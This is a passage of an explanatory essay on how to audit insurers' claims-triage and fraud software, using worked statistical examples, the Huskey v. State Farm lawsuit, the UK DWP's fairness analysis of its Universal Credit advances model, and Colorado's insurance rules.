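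In a blind second review, another examiner decides the claim without seeing the software's output or the first decision. The two examiners can often agree by chance. If each continued benefits in a random 90% of cases, they would agree on 82% of files. Agreement on 91% of files is therefore only halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which is a score of 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance.

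The insurer also needs to know how often two people agree when neither has seen the software's answer. Adjusters differ widely on identical claims, so nobody can expect a model to agree with them more often than they agree with one another. A second examiner who reads the same incomplete file may repeat the first one's mistake.

### Running new software beside the old process

Before an insurer relies on new software, it can run the software on live claims for a few months while staff work as usual and never see the results. This is cheap, delays nobody, and shows which claimants would be treated differently if the insurer adopted the software.

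Suppose an insurer's old process refers 300 of 5,000 motor claims to investigators. In a trial on the same claims, with its scores hidden from staff, a new model would also refer 300, but only 180 of them are the same. The insurer can check whether the 120 claimants only the new model would refer are older, poorer or more likely to live in one city. It can't tell whether those referrals would be correct, because nobody investigated the claims. It also can't tell from the trial how staff will behave once they can see the scores.

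### Why some claims should bypass the software

The same gap affects almost every accuracy figure an insurer can calculate from its own records. In the earlier example, two cities had 100 fraudulent claims each, and a model referred 300 claims in the first city and 900 in the second. If investigators confirm 30 frauds in the first city and 60 in the second, the insurer's records will show twice as much fraud in the second city, although the true number is the same in both.

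A new model trained on those records would rate claims from the second city as even more suspicious. It would refer more of them, and investigators would find more fraud there because they were looking harder. The model would also score well when the insurer tested it on past cases, because its predictions would be checked against the same lopsided records.

The solution is to have people examine a random sample of claims, whatever the software recommends. Because the sample is random, the proportion found to be fraudulent is an unbiased estimate of the proportion among all claims.

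This can be expensive when fraud is rare. If about 1% of claims in each city are fraudulent, a random sample of 200 from each would contain about two frauds, and one city could easily have four and the other none by chance. With 2,000 from each, investigators would expect to find about 20 frauds per city. That would be enough to cast serious doubt on a claim that one city's fraud rate is twice the other's, but it would take 4,000 investigations, almost all of honest people.

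The method costs much less when the question is whether someone still qualifies, which is the one that matters in disability insurance. If about 10% of long-term claimants no longer qualify, auditors could estimate that share to within about three percentage points from a random sample of 400.

### Comparing honest claimants in different groups

A simple test of fairness is to compare how often software flags honest claims from different groups. If it flags 4% of honest claims from one group and 8% from another, honest people in the second group are twice as likely to be investigated.

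How strongly that gap suggests a real difference depends on the number of claims. Suppose the software flagged 40 of 1,000 honest claims in one group and 80 of 1,000 in the other. If it treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one in 5,000 audits. If it flagged 4 of 100 and 8 of 100 instead, chance would produce such a gap in about three in ten audits.

The small audit hasn't shown that the software is fair, though an insurer might be tempted to say it has. The results are compatible with the second group's rate being anywhere from slightly lower than the first group's to more than ten percentage points higher. An auditor would need about 550 honest claims in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 4% and 8%. For smaller groups, many disability insurers would have to combine several years of claims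 to reach that number.

The auditor also has to know which claims were honest, which again requires random checks. The share of flagged claims that turn out to be fraudulent is easier to measure without such checks, but it may be equal across groups even when honest people in those groups are treated very differently.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claims, 20 of them fraudulent in the first group and 100 in the second. The model catches 80% of the fraud in both groups, and half of its flags are correct in both. It therefore flags 16 honest people in the first group and 80 in the second, which is 1.6% of the first group's honest claimants and 8.9% of the second's. The insurer could truthfully say that its flags are equally reliable for both groups, even though honest claimants in the second are over five times as likely to be flagged.

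When fraud rates differ, a model that catches the same share of the fraud in both groups can't equalise both measures unless it flags no honest people. Another model could equalise them, but only by catching a much smaller share of the fraud in the second group. Someone therefore has to decide which measure matters more. For triage, the share of honest claimants flagged seems the better choice, because the delay harms them.

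### Estimating race from surname and address

Auditors can easily compare age groups because insurers hold dates of birth. But US insurers often don't record race, in which case auditors have to estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts from census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname and adjusts them for where the person lives.

If 40% of people with a claimant's surname are Black and 60% are white, ignoring other groups, the surname alone gives an estimated 40% chance that the claimant is Black. If a Black American is also five times as likely as a white American to live in the claimant's neighbourhood, the odds change from 40:60 to 200:60, and the estimated chance rises to about 77%.

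An auditor who infers race from surnames and addresses will misclassify some people, because many surnames are common among both Black and white Americans, some people change theirs when they marry, and an address reveals little in a mixed neighbourhood. If these errors are unrelated to who gets flagged, they make the gap in flag rates look smaller than it is. An auditor who puts one person in five in the wrong group would measure true rates of 4% and 8% as 4.8% and 7.2%.

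Errors in inferring race can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose that in one neighbourhood, 700 of 1,000 claimants are Black, the rest are white, and the model flags 10% of each group. In another, 100 of 1,000 are Black, the rest are white, and it flags 4% of each group. Across both neighbourhoods, the model flags about 9.3% of Black claimants and 5.5% of white claimants. If the auditor assigns everyone the majority race of their neighbourhood, the measured rates become 10% and 4%, and the gap grows from under four percentage points to six.

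Auditors can avoid that error by counting each person as, say, 70% Black and 30% white instead of assigning them a single race. But this would miss any difference in how an insurer treats Black and white neighbours with similar names, because the auditor can't tell them apart. None of these methods can reliably identify which individuals the software harmed.

Estimating people's race can still expose a real problem. US tax returns don't ask about race, so a research team led by Stanford estimated it from names and addresses. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag* (2025) reports that the team found Black taxpayers three to five times as likely as others to face a tax audit in certain instances, such as when they claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers. The tax agency, which used an algorithm to select returns, confirmed in 2023 that it had disproportionately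 audited Black taxpayers in some instances. Daniel Ho, who led the research, told Bloomberg Law that different modelling choices can produce larger or smaller disparities from the same training data. An auditor who checks only the data could therefore miss the cause of a disparity.

### Huskey v. State Farm

State Farm, the largest home insurer in Illinois, faces a lawsuit alleging that its claims software has this kind of effect on Black homeowners. Dan Schwarcz, who studies insurance law at the University of Minnesota, told Bloomberg Law that he knew of no earlier insurance case that made such an allegation about machine learning.

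Hail damaged Jacqueline Huskey's roof in June 2021. According to her *Class Action Complaint* (2022), State Farm took more than a month to respond and almost four months to grant her claim, and it covered only repairs inside the house. Meanwhile, water leaking through the roof damaged her kitchen and two bathrooms. A second homeowner, Riian Wynn, joined the case in 2023 and says her claim took three months longer than a white neighbour's.

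The evidence for a wider pattern comes from a 2021 survey by the polling company YouGov of State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states.

| Experience with a claim | 648 white policyholders | 151 Black policyholders |
|---|---|---|
| State Farm paid within a month | 39% | 30% |
| State Farm asked for extra paperwork | 46% | 64% |
| Claim took three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% |

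The paperwork result is the strongest. If the respondents were typical of State Farm's customers, the true gap in paperwork is probably between about 9 and 27 percentage points, while the gap in fast payment could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. The complaint reports the third result at a weaker level of statistical significance than the other two.

These differences are large enough to deserve an explanation, but the survey can't show what caused them. It depends on what people remembered, and the percentages in the complaint don't adjust for the type or size of the damage. The respondents also didn't know how State Farm had sorted their claims. The complaint alleges that the cause is software that separates simple claims from suspicious or complex ones, but it does so "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for allegations their client believes but can't yet prove.

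State Farm denies the allegations. A spokesman told Bloomberg Law that the company treats customers fairly and is "dedicated to paying what we owe, promptly and courteously". In court, it argued that a federal law protecting state regulation of insurance blocked the case, and that the homeowners hadn't plausibly shown that its practices had a discriminatory effect.

In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed some of the claims but let the central one continue. For that claim, the homeowners must show that a neutral-looking practice unlawfully burdened Black customers more, but not that State Farm meant to discriminate. Kendall found that they "plausibly allege a connection" between the company's policy and the disparities, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023).

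Progress since then has been very slow. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* shows that in February 2024, 14 months after Huskey sued, neither the court nor the plaintiffs knew whether State Farm had any such tools. The judge remarked that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure" either. He told the parties to identify the tools first and left data on all customers' claims for a second stage.

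In January 2025, another judge granted State Farm a protective order and mostly denied the plaintiffs' request for more documents, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025). The two sides were still exchanging evidence in February 2026, and Black Belt News Network described the case as at the same stage in May. The court has not certified a class or decided whether State Farm discriminated.

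An auditor could settle much of this with the claims data, by comparing similar roof claims to find where the gap appears. If Black homeowners' claims were more likely to go into the slow queue, the sorting would be at fault, but the software might not be the cause if the gap opened only after claims reached an adjuster. The plaintiffs' lawyers want the court to order State Farm to monitor or audit its tools, according to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit*.

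### The UK's audit of benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published the kind of comparison that is missing from the State Farm case. DWP offers advances to people who can't wait for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. A model scores requests for fraud risk and refers the riskiest to an employee, who approves or declines them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) examines a year of requests up to March 2025.

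The table shows two ratios for each group. A referral ratio of 2 means the model referred the group's requests twice as often as the comparison group's. DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee declined the advance.

| Group | Comparison group | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
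| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

DWP tests whether chance could explain each difference, and calls a ratio "notable" only if it falls below 0.80 or above 1.25. These thresholds are sensible because, with enough requests, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. The model referred people aged 66 or older 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but the older group made up only 0.1% of the data, and DWP rightly advises caution about the comparison.

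DWP treats a result as good if both ratios move in the same direction, reasoning that the model is then tracking fraud. By that standard, the model did well on couples, illness and younger claimants, and badly on people over 45 and non-UK nationals. DWP decided to retrain the model but keep using it, and concluded there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination.

That conclusion leaves out how often each group was referred. Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as referrals of UK nationals, but there were 2.27 times as many per request, so a request from a non-UK national was at least 2.27 times as likely to end in a needless referral. For people aged 55 to 65, the figure is at least 2.8. DWP's standard also allows more referrals in a group where a larger share of them prove correct, which can mean allowing a heavier burden on honest young people.

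The burden appears light. Half of the people whom the model referred and an employee then approved got their money within a day of asking, while most people whom no fraud check flagged were paid the same day. A day's wait matters to someone with no money for food, but it is much shorter than a three-week insurance investigation. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and it excludes honest people whom an employee wrongly declined.

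DWP's method is better than its conclusion. It sends employees a random sample of low-risk requests along with the high-risk ones, and doesn't tell them the score or that a model made the referral. From this sample, it calculates that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. DWP says it combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This must mean that it samples the same fraction of each or adjusts the result, because an even mixture can't produce a ratio above 2.

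But readers can't tell from the 2.9 how many honest people the model refers. If 5% of requests were fraudulent, about 14.5% of referrals would be correct and the other 85.5% would involve honest people. DWP published the ratios between groups without the rates behind them, so readers can't do this calculation with real figures.

The audit also covers only age among the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. Too few of the people referred had answered DWP's optional questions about the other eight, which include race and disability. Reporting an illness isn't the same as having a disability, so the low ratio for illness can't substitute for data on disability.

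The IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the model again and reported in August that nationality "is not a risk factor" in it (IMA, 2026). DWP had shown the watchdog classified information that it couldn't publish. The finding doesn't explain the ratio of 2.27, because a model that doesn't use nationality can still treat foreign nationals differently by using other facts that correlate with it.

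### Colorado's missing test for claims

Regulators have paid more attention to testing how insurers set prices than how they handle claims. New York's insurance regulator, for instance, told insurers in 2024 how to test for unfair discrimination in underwriting and pricing, but its letter doesn't cover claims. Colorado looks like an exception. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) prohibits unfair discrimination in any insurance practice, and the law firm Mayer Brown lists claims management among the six practices the law covers.

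The state's detailed rules are much narrower. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) applies to individual life, private motor and health insurance. It leaves out home insurance, so it wouldn't help a Colorado homeowner in Huskey's position, and it also leaves out disability cover like the warehouse worker's. It applies only to outside data about consumers, such as credit scores and social media habits, and to models that use such data. A motor insurer whose fraud model used only its own claims records could fall outside it.

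Covered insurers must keep a version-controlled inventory of these models, monitor them for changes in performance, and have an officer sign an annual report. The report must also describe their tests for racial discrimination, following requirements set by the regulator, but the regulator hasn't set any yet. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that a notice reissued in June 2026 excuses all three types of insurer from that part of the report until the regulator sets those requirements.

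The Colorado Division of Insurance already planned separate discussions on claims management when it chose to start with life insurance underwriting, according to *You're Invited*, its notice for a February 2022 meeting. Almost five years later, it still has no testing standard in force for either. The delay matters more now because the state's new AI Act will treat insurers subject to the older insurance law as complying with the Act in their insurance business.

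When testing is voluntary, many insurers don't do it regularly. Black Belt News Network reports that nearly a third of the health insurers in an NAIC survey don't regularly test their models for bias. NAIC's new examination questions cover how insurers test, but don't set a result that a claims model has to achieve.

### Extra tests for language models

A language model, unlike a fixed rule, may give a different answer when someone runs the same claim again, puts the pages in a different order or writes a date another way. An insurer that tests each file once could miss these differences.

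Suppose a model sends a file to the right queue 97% of the time and its mistakes are random. Testing each file once would show 97% accuracy, but if each file were run ten times, only about 74% would go to the right queue every time. Systems with several agents can be even less stable. Richardson and colleagues warn that errors in what the agents pass to one another can make results vary from run to run.

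An insurer could test whether triage is consistent by running each of 1,000 old files ten times, with small changes that shouldn't matter, and counting how many claims moved between the fast queue and the slow one. It could also change only the claimant's name. If that changed the route, the name would be affecting triage when it shouldn't, although passing this test wouldn't rule out bias through an address or occupation.

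Medical summaries need a different test, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out an important fact, such as a second operation. Checking each statement against the page it cites won't reveal the omission. Clinicians would have to read the full files first, list the facts that could change the decision, and only then check which ones the summary contains.

If auditors list five important facts in each of 100 files and the summaries omit 15 of the 500, the omission rate is 3%. But if those 15 omissions are in 15 different files, 15% of claimants have a summary that omits an important fact. The insurer should report the 15% figure. It should also check whom the omissions hurt, since a model that mostly omits facts favouring the claimant is worse than one that omits facts at random.

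If clinicians check the summaries of 100 files and find no omissions, about 3% of all summaries could still be incomplete. An insurer that handles 20,000 claims a year could then be deciding 600 of them from incomplete summaries, and it would need a larger test to rule that out. It should also repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

### What outsiders can see

Very little of this evidence is public. The documents that insurers file under Colorado's regulation are confidential, as are their answers to the NAIC's questions. Suppliers' case studies report faster closures and lower reserves, but not how many honest claimants the software delayed.

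Lawsuits sometimes reveal more. In August 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that in lawsuits, State Farm must disclose trade secrets about its claims handling under court supervision (Rabb, 2026, *State Farm Must Give Up Trade Secrets in Claims Lawsuits*). That helps the people suing, but it doesn't give other customers or researchers a way to check the system.

Even DWP needed outside pressure to disclose its analyses. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that Public Law Project had to use freedom of information law to obtain an earlier one, which found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP promised to publish its analyses after criticism from a parliamentary committee, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. Freedom of information law doesn't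 generally apply to private insurers, and a parliamentary committee is unlikely to question one about a particular fraud model.

A duty to publish results would change this more than a duty to publish policies. Colorado already has a limited example in health insurance. According to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Notice of Adoption*, a 2024 law requires insurers to post on their public websites how many prior authorisation requests they approve and deny. The division's *B-4.156 Concerning Deadline Extension for Prior Authorization Reporting* gave them until 1 May 2026 to post the first figures. These totals don't separate requests that software influenced from the rest, but they show that insurers can publish outcomes without revealing how their systems work.

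Each insurer could publish a short annual table showing referrals, waiting times and full payments for every tool that refers or ranks claims. The table would include the same figures for a random sample of claims that bypassed the tool, and would break the results down by age and, where the estimates are good enough, by race. Fraudsters would learn almost nothing from it, because it would not reveal the model's threshold or features.

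It would fit well in the AI supplement that Cole and colleagues want US insurers to add to the annual statements they already file, so that regulators can follow how insurers' use of AI changes. The proposed supplement covers how insurers use AI and would need to include these outcomes too. Small insurers could combine three years of claims, since a table based on four flagged people in one group and eight in another would show very little.
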